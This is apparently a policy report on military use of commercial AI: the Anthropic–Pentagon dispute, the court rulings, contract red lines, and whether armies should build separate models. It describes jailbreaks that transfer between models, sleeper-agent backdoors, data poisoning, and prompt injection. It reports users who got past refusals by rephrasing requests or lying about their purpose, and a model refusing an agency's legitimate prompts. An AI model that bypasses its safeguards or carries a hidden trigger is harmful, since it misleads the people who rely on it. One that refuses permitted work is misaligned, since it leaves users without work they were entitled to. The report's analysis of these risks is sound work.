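The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, had more trouble with safeguards than the military did. In 2025 it used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to adapt the service to the agency's work. The military had a more permissive version, so the strictness of the safeguards depended on which version a government user had.

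### From the 2025 contract to the federal ban

In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It made similar deals that month with OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to the Brennan Center. The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's two limits and didn't treat them as a security problem. Its counterintelligence agency cleared the company for top-secret work while the limits were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

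The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

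Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained the limits on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the administration's name for the Defense Department (Amodei, 2026). He supported lawful spying on foreign targets but not mass surveillance at home. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with the technology.

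He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, mainly because he considered current models too unreliable to run them. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and that the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

Hegseth had met Amodei two days earlier. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products endanger national security systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential.

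Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He made the designation formal on March 3. The next day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the justification for it, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

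### Claude in the Iran campaign

US forces were striking Iran by February 28, the day after the ban, and the phase-out period let them keep using Claude. The Brennan Center describes reports that the Pentagon used AI to generate hundreds of recommended targets, locate and rank them, and assess whether attacking them would be legal. One system the Pentagon used was Maven, Palantir's software for searching satellite images, drone footage, social media and other data. Claude ran inside Maven, where it helped speed up target analysis, produced other intelligence and simulated battlefield scenarios.

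Anthropic forbids its ordinary customers to use Claude for targeting. But the reported use in Iran seems to have complied with the terms that apply to the military, since the targets were foreign and people approved the strikes. The military confirmed using advanced AI tools and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If that is accurate, the military did not have to bypass any safeguard to get Claude's help choosing bombing targets.

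Human approval can be a weak check when a model produces targets quickly, and a limit on fully autonomous weapons doesn't guarantee that reviewers have enough time. An officer reviewing 300 recommendations in a ten-hour shift would have two minutes for each. The Brennan Center cites media investigations that found Israeli analysts, under intense pressure to approve targets in Gaza quickly, didn't corroborate them properly. It also cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. Those figures aren't for Claude, but they suggest how much checking a recommendation may need.

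The Pentagon eventually replaced Claude. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported on September 10 that the Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI workload off Anthropic. A day later, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a fast-tracked move to other suppliers and the first deployments of leading models tuned for military use.

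### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts. The early rulings split, as did the final ones. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing.

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
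|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (September 25) |

Much of the argument was about what Anthropic could do to a model once the military had it. Michael had warned in a memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But Lin found undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model. To change one, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

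Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She thought the government's other actions were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation, and federal agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model. Her ruling also blocked Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order to contractors, but it left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another supplier.

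The D.C. Circuit's majority attributed Anthropic's exclusion to a failed negotiation. Judge Gregory Katsas's reasoning, quoted at length in Volokh (2026), *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, relies heavily on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon hired it and acted against it only when it refused a contract term. This is a good argument that advocacy alone didn't cause the exclusion, but it explains less well why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The D.C. Circuit didn't have to rule on that order.

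The majority also interpreted control over a model more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports its reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use an old version forever. The majority read the 2018 law to mean that Anthropic's good intentions didn't matter. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

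That fear combines two dangers, a remote shutdown by Anthropic and a refusal that Claude learned in training. Anthropic could hardly shut Claude down remotely without access to it, but a trained refusal needs no such access, and the commercial Claude did refuse some of the health agency's prompts. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes the government's related concern that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its products. Testing each version before use should catch many such refusals, but it can't catch all of them, just as developers can't anticipate every jailbreak. Any model with refusal training, not only Anthropic's, could refuse a legitimate military request.

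In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" more narrowly. Because the law lists it alongside acts such as sabotage, she took it to mean deliberate and deceptive interference. Anthropic, however, had stated its restrictions openly. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed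 rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic therefore entered December with a partial victory. Lin's ruling protects its business with civilian agencies and its non-Pentagon business with military contractors. But the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems, including those that contractors supply.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

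OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its red lines are similar to Anthropic's two limits, and also rule out high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI has some technical control too, because it can run its own safeguards alongside the model and place its engineers with the military. The models must also stay in the cloud, so the military can't load them onto a drone.

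The Pentagon accepted red lines from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic. Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use, so the Pentagon probably didn't think OpenAI's red lines ruled out anything lawful. If so, it could later argue that the contract forbids only what is already illegal. OpenAI might disagree, but a dispute over the wording would make its position harder to enforce. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press, but he wasn't a neutral judge because he had just lost the business to OpenAI.

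Google and xAI have had Pentagon agreements since July 2025. At the February meeting, Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never have a veto over the military. He was negotiating, so his remarks are weak evidence of what those suppliers' contracts contain. But if the contracts follow his January order, Google and xAI place no limits on the military beyond those already in law.

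| Limit | What it rests on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Contract | Anthropic can't detect or block a breach |
| OpenAI's red lines | Contract, plus OpenAI's safeguards and engineers | The Pentagon may read the terms as no stricter than the law |
| "Any lawful use", which Hegseth ordered for all AI contracts | Law and the Pentagon's own rules | Some uses that worried Anthropic are legal |

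The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows weapons that find and fire on targets by themselves if senior officials check that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Brennan Center says this phrase could mean only that people decide where and how to use the weapon. The directive also requires testing, but the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of it. For surveillance, the military can buy large sets of Americans' personal data without a court's approval, and internal intelligence rules do little to restrict this.

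Contracts can add limits that the law lacks, but they are hard to enforce against a government. A company usually can't stop work on a federal contract just because it thinks the government broke the terms, although some types of agreement give it more freedom. If it stopped and a court later sided with the government, it could owe heavy damages. The company also has to find out about a breach before it can respond.

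### Surveillance that looks like data analysis

Mass surveillance might not require a jailbreak. This is a more serious concern than the one many people had when OpenAI announced its agreement, which was that the military would jailbreak its models. Suppose an analyst has a table of phone locations and asks a model for code that lists every phone seen in the same square on three different days. A city could use that code to count regular commuters, and the analyst could use it to identify people who keep attending protests.

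The model would also need information about whose phones they were. A contract that allows foreign intelligence but forbids domestic surveillance permits the analyst's request if the phones belong to foreigners, but not if they belong to Americans. The table might contain only numbers, and the developer couldn't look at the data on a classified network to find out whose they were.

Defenders of OpenAI's agreement can reply that *mass* surveillance requires a large scale, which gives safeguards many chances to catch it. If a safeguard recognised just 1 percent of forbidden requests, and each request were independent, the chance of making 1,000 requests without being caught would be about 1 in 23,000, so the safeguard wouldn't have to be very good. But if the requests look like ordinary data analysis, the safeguard might recognise only one in 100,000, and the chance of making all 1,000 without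 being caught would be about 99 percent. An analyst might also need far fewer requests, because code that a model writes once can search millions of records.

Documented misuse mostly supports the worry about data analysis. The Iranian security units and the consultant in Mali got surveillance tools from Claude by asking for software, which worked more reliably than openly asking it to spy on someone.

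A military user might still have to jailbreak a model that recognised a request as forbidden, unless the developer had already relaxed the safeguard. The user linked to a Chinese police academy had to rephrase a refused request, and Vals AI's researchers had to lie about their purpose before GPT-6 Astra would mark many targets.

None of this shows that the Pentagon has used a model for mass surveillance of Americans. The known cases involve other countries' agencies, which used Claude without Anthropic's approval. In those cases, however, Anthropic could review conversations and link suspicious accounts, which it couldn't do with Claude Gov. If surveillance was hard to recognise with that access, it would probably be harder on a classified network.

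OpenAI's engineers might notice a suspicious project if they could see how the military used the model over time. They would need to know what data the military was searching and why, which it might not tell them. A better classifier couldn't supply that information. Someone with the authority to inspect the data and the orders behind a project would have a better chance of noticing a problem, whether or not they worked for OpenAI.

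### Who should set the limits?

The strongest reason to let the government decide how its armed forces use AI is that voters can replace a president but not the head of Anthropic. After the appeals court's April ruling, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that control over the military belongs to the commander in chief and the Department of War, "not a tech company". If every supplier imposed its own limits, a commander might also have to remember which model would help with which part of an operation.

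Thayer (2026) makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Such a call could delay the response to a missile attack.

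Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its stated limits. The Pentagon had complained that an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in one operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. But Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use. He also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

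Armed forces have good reason to listen when developers say what their models can't do reliably. Developers train the models and study their failures, and an army that ignored a warning about autonomous weapons could kill its own soldiers as well as civilians. The Pentagon can test models too, and it knows more about combat than Anthropic does. But a commercial supplier usually has reason to exaggerate what its product can do, so a warning deserves particular attention when the supplier loses a contract by giving it.

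This argument is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic did raise a technical concern, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended. But its main objection was that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and it would presumably object even if Claude worked perfectly. Engineers have no special authority on that question, though they can still decline to help, as a printer can decline to print a poster.

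The government's claim to answer to voters is also weaker for secret programmes, which voters can't judge. Congress could oversee these programmes on their behalf, but the Brennan Center says Congress has done very little about the military's use of AI. A developer's limit can help where there is no law, but it is a poor substitute for one because the company can change its terms whenever it likes, and the public may never see them.

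Amodei, Thayer and Lin take different sides in the public dispute, but all three accept that Anthropic is free to refuse to sell and that the Pentagon is free to buy elsewhere. They disagree about whether the government may also label a company a security risk for holding to its terms. If it may, other developers will have a strong reason not to propose limits, including sensible ones based on what they know about how their models fail.

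Even without such penalties, one company's refusal has limited effect. The Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work away from Anthropic in about six months. Anthropic could decide whether Claude was used for surveillance or autonomous warfare, but it couldn't stop the military from using another model. A law could prohibit these uses for every model. The Brennan Center wants Congress to restrict autonomous weapons, require testing before and during the use of risky military AI, and pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. That bill would stop government agencies from buying certain sensitive data about Americans without legal process, whichever company's model they planned to analyse it with.

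## Should armed forces use models built separately from commercial ones?

Armed forces have a good case for building their own models for narrow jobs where a mistake can kill, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage. The case is weaker for general-purpose models like Claude and ChatGPT, which would cost a defence ministry billions to match. A separately built model can still be inaccurate, and an enemy can still trick it into making errors.

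### The security argument

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that a military that adopts a commercial model inherits its weaknesses. Some jailbreaks carry over from one model to another, so an enemy could practise on a public chatbot and then attack a military system built on similar technology. Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that retraining the model on military data or adding guardrails would reliably help, because the same attacks could get past both measures.

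An enemy could also tamper with the training data. Developers collect much of it from the public web, and Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which attackers could guarantee that such datasets included malicious examples. They also warn of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until they encounter a particular trigger. A model that had learned to overlook vehicles with a certain marking might pass every ordinary test, because the testers wouldn't know to include the marking. The people who label data and rate a model's answers could do similar damage, deliberately or carelessly.

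Military engineers guard against sabotage by tracking and documenting everything that goes into a system during development and manufacture, a practice called traceability. If a helicopter part cracks, investigators can look up who made it and which other helicopters have parts from the same batch. If a commercial model mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, the army has no comparable record of the web pages and raters that contributed to the error. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore conclude that armed forces may need to insulate their AI from commercial models. They also cite the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned in 2023 that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

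Traceability seems to be the strongest part of this argument, because better safeguards don't provide it. For example, a classifier that screens a model's answers can't reveal who labelled the model's training data.

But an army gets traceability only if it controls the data from the start. A general language model needs a vast amount of text, and an army that gathered it from the web would risk collecting the same poisoned pages. A model that only recognises vehicles needs much less data, and the army could take the photographs itself and record who labelled each one. Traceability is therefore a better reason to build small models for particular jobs than to build a general military language model.

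### Do attacks carry over to every model?

Khlaaf and colleagues write that it is "always possible" to construct attacks that transfer across all existing models. They cite only a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues for this claim. Results from tests in 2026 are more mixed.

Attacks still carry over easily between weakly defended models. Of the 500 attacks that FAR.AI's expert assembled, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least

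385 + 231 − 500 = 116

of them must therefore have broken both. But none was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks like those that worked for the GAO's investigators, so an attack that breaks all four could exist. A patient attacker may still get past every model's guardrails, one model at a time. But an enemy can no longer assume that a trick that works on one company's chatbot will work on another's.

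These results are less reassuring for armed forces than for civilians. The strongest commercial safeguards rely on classifiers that can block an answer, whereas Claude Gov's monitoring could only give prompts a risk score, so it may have been easier to jailbreak than the public Claude. An enemy could also practise on the public Claude before trying to jailbreak Claude Gov. With a separately built model, the enemy would have no public version to practise on, though someone could still steal a copy.

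### Misused models and misled models

Jailbreak tests don't cover attacks by outsiders who manipulate what a model reads or sees, which may matter more on a battlefield. In FAR.AI's tests, the attacker is the user, who wants help that the developer means to withhold. In a military system, the user may be an honest analyst, and the attacker may be an enemy who leaves behind a document containing instructions for the model (known as prompt injection) or disguises a tank so that the model classifies it as a bus.

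| | Forbidden help | Misleading input |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | Someone who can alter the documents or scenes that the model examines |
| Result | A dangerous answer | A wrong answer that looks routine |
| Possible defences | Refusal training, classifiers and account reviews | Other sensors, human checks and limits on what the model can do |

If a disguised tank fools a model into reporting that a road is clear, a classifier trained to detect weapons recipes won't block the report. The 2026 jailbreak results therefore don't show how well Claude or GPT would resist an enemy's deception.

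American law treats tampering, data leaks, prompt injection and jailbreaks as different threats. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) explains that the annual defence act requires a Pentagon-wide AI security policy to address all four.

A separate model would help a little against deception, because the enemy couldn't easily test a disguise on it before the battle. But it would still have to read captured documents and look at enemy vehicles.

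Armies also have to guard against misuse through authorised accounts. In Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails*, the former Pentagon cyber official Mieke Eoyang imagines a disgruntled service member asking a model how to evade security and sell classified data. An outsider with a stolen login could also pass for an authorised user. Eoyang accepts that a rule against helping to kill people makes little sense for an army, but wants new guardrails to replace the ones the military removes. Some of the new ones might alert a user's commander. A military-only model would need such guardrails just as much, and the army might have to develop them without a commercial developer's experience.

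### How safe is safe enough?

Armed forces have to know whether a model is reliable enough for the job, whoever builds it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies' own evaluations can't establish this. They want defence systems to meet the kind of risk thresholds engineers have used since the Cold War.

A risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone has to act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave society to decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now both estimate the risks and decide which ones to accept.

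Engineers can turn a threshold into a target for a particular safety function. Khlaaf and West give the example of safety integrity levels (SILs), which classify systems by how often they fail when needed. If p is the highest failure rate a level allows, a system has to pass about

n ≈ 3 / p

independent trials without a single failure to show with 95 percent confidence that it meets the level. The last column of this table gives the result.

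| Level | Failure rate when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | about 30,000 |

If an army relied on a model to keep schools off its target list, Claude Opus 5.5 would fall far short of even SIL 1, because it marked the school in Minab in 22 of Vals AI's 32 trials. If a model never marked the school in 32 trials, that would be just enough evidence for SIL 1, and only for that school. The comparison is rough, because a real system might also include a human reviewer or a list of protected buildings that would catch the mistake.

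Small error rates can add up when one system's output goes into another. Khlaaf and West describe the Israeli military's use of general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, despite evidence that such models are poor at Arabic. The results can then feed into other systems that help select targets. If transcription, translation and identification were each right 90 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only

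0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73 percent

of the time.

A company's benchmark scores don't give an army the evidence it needs. Aviation regulators approve each aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, not with a general test for vehicles. Khlaaf and West argue that a high score on general puzzles likewise can't show that a model is fit to find targets. Military testers are supposed to check that a system meets its safety specification and does its job in real conditions without unacceptable risk. Red-teaming can find harmful answers, but it can't show that a system is safe enough for a use nobody has defined.

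Khlaaf and West also accuse the companies of misusing the term "safety case". In engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. It has to show that the system meets a threshold set beforehand. They say that Google DeepMind's safety framework instead derives the threshold from the safety case, which lets the company choose its own threshold.

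This criticism is convincing for targeting. FAR.AI's results are useful for comparing safeguards, but a commander can't use them to work out how often a model will mistake a medic for a soldier. But thresholds are harder to apply when an enemy chooses the inputs. A model might fail on only one picture in 10,000, but an enemy who found that picture could use it every time.

Khlaaf and West don't propose a threshold for military AI, and they acknowledge that agreeing on one could take years or decades. They also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason not to rely on averages alone, but a commander choosing between a model and an exhausted analyst still needs to know which makes fewer deadly mistakes.

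Their argument also applies to an army's own models, though they think general-purpose training gives a model more ways to fail. Khlaaf went further when the Pentagon gave contracts to four AI companies in 2025. In comments that the AI Now Institute republished, Khlaaf said the companies' models probably wouldn't meet defence thresholds and were a much greater threat than purpose-built ones. One example was Grok, which praised Hitler after its developer changed its instructions. The episode shows how quickly a company can alter a public chatbot, but it is less relevant to a classified network where the military tests each new version before using it.

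### What would armies give up?

Khlaaf and colleagues concede that military-only models would still be inaccurate, and that an enemy could still extract data by studying their answers. The leaks might be worse, because a model trained on secret intelligence could reveal more sensitive information than one trained on public web pages, although fewer people would be able to query it. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore ask governments to assess whether such models are feasible, more accurate and better at protecting intelligence before committing to them.

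Cost is the most obvious obstacle to building separate military models. CSIS reported in 2024 that the leading companies had spent tens of billions of dollars developing and deploying their models. By comparison, the start-up Smack Technologies had raised $32 million to build AI for combat planning, according to Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026).

Sherman Williams, who invests in such companies, admits that none of their models will beat the leading ones on reasoning tests. But he argues that a model 85 percent as capable is better if it runs at the front and troops there can't connect to the data centre that hosts the leading model. Williams has money at stake, but he is right about units whose connections the enemy can jam. His argument doesn't apply to a clerk at headquarters with a reliable connection.

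A "military-specific" model also isn't necessarily built separately. Williams describes the start-ups as adapting open-source models for classified use. Retraining may help those models handle military language better, but the army still won't know where all the original training data came from.

Giving up the best commercial models could make an army less secure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that senior officials at the National Security Agency wanted Anthropic's Mythos because finding and repairing flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without it. An army that rejected Mythos to avoid some vulnerabilities might take longer to fix others.

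A ministry's own model could also be out of date by the time it was ready. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake because the leading company changes every month, or perhaps every week. The Pentagon can switch between suppliers, but it would be reluctant to abandon a model it had spent years and billions of dollars building.

Restricted systems can also be frustrating to use. One US official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where GenAI.mil didn't yet let them build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, and it reflects the surrounding software more than the model. But staff who find the approved tool too slow may be tempted to paste their work into a public one. Khlaaf and colleagues quote Craig Martell, of the Pentagon's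 AI office, warning that entering information into a public AI tool is like releasing it to the public.

### Can open-weight models give armies more control?

An army can also run an open-weight model on its own computers. CSIS argues that this would let the army study the model's failures and hire a different contractor to maintain it. The US Army already pays for similar freedom when it buys hardware. For a helicopter programme worth nearly $70 billion, it rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bidder didn't offer enough access to the technical data needed for maintenance.

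Open weights give an army more control over a model, but the model's origins can still be hard to trace because a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data secret. An enemy can also download the same model and look for weaknesses at leisure.

The Pentagon has fewer open-weight models to choose from than most buyers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban on the Pentagon's use of DeepSeek and other AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. The ban presumably covers Moonshot's Kimi models, which are among the strongest open-weight models.

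An opinion writer in Fortune (2026) wants the United States to consider government-led models or open-weight ones designed for defence, reasoning that the country builds its own ships and designs its own weapons. But private contractors do much of that work, so the comparison doesn't show that the government should train its own models.

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces the military's dependence on AI companies to decades of outsourcing. For example, taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI, especially the data systems, while continuing to buy commercial technology. They accept that this would be expensive and inefficient at first.

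Their proposal looks more practical than separating military models completely from commercial ones. A military that owns its data and its tests can compare suppliers and replace a model that fails. It would still have to trust what each supplier says about how its model was trained, so this approach suits logistics and paperwork better than target recognition.

### What the United States and Britain do

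The United States mostly adapts commercial models and runs them on restricted networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, agreed in May to supply both proprietary and open-source models for classified networks. It was unclear whether all eight already had permission to operate there. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, welcomed the variety because users who compare several models can learn that their answers differ. She also wanted people trained not to trust the models too readily.

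Adoption has been fast. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 and had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). By September 1, the Pentagon had also opened special versions of ChatGPT and Grok to 3 million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

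US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) gives a Pentagon team until June 1, 2027 to develop a common standard for assessing these models. The standard must cover performance, testing, security and documentation of how developers built each model. The Pentagon then has until January 1, 2028, more than two years after GenAI.mil opened, to assess its major AI systems. The team must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, much as Khlaaf and West recommend, but Pentagon officials will set the levels without the public deliberation that Khlaaf and West want.

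US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) also addresses tampering. It requires a security framework that covers poisoned data, insider threats and sabotage, and extends to the data that contractors use to develop their models. But the Pentagon must weigh these protections against how much they slow AI development, so it could decide that full traceability would slow it too much.

A proposed Senate bill would require companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million to report to the Pentagon who can access their models' weights and training, and any sabotage of the models or data (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have 72 hours to report a security incident such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability. These reports could expose some of the tampering that worries Khlaaf and colleagues,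 but only if the company noticed it.

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* applies both to AI systems the ministry buys and to those it develops itself. It covers some uses of large language models, as well as software that identifies objects in surveillance images. In October 2025, a defence minister confirmed that AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standards, and give the same level of assurance, as AI the ministry develops (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025).

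The British approach makes a model's reliability more important than its maker. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that guidance for suppliers calls for evidence about the whole system, so a model's test scores alone won't be enough. This fits the view of Khlaaf and West that armies should judge AI in the setting where they will use it. According to UK Defence Journal, each major defence organisation now has a senior officer who oversees compliance.

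It is harder to tell how much protection the directive gives in practice. The cover note to the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* calls it an "aiming point" and says that many of the supporting tools are still in development. Lee (2026), in *Defence AI*, describes British forces already using language models on wargame results and large volumes of reconnaissance data. Lee works for a company that sells AI security, but his concern that adoption is outpacing oversight is consistent with the cover note.
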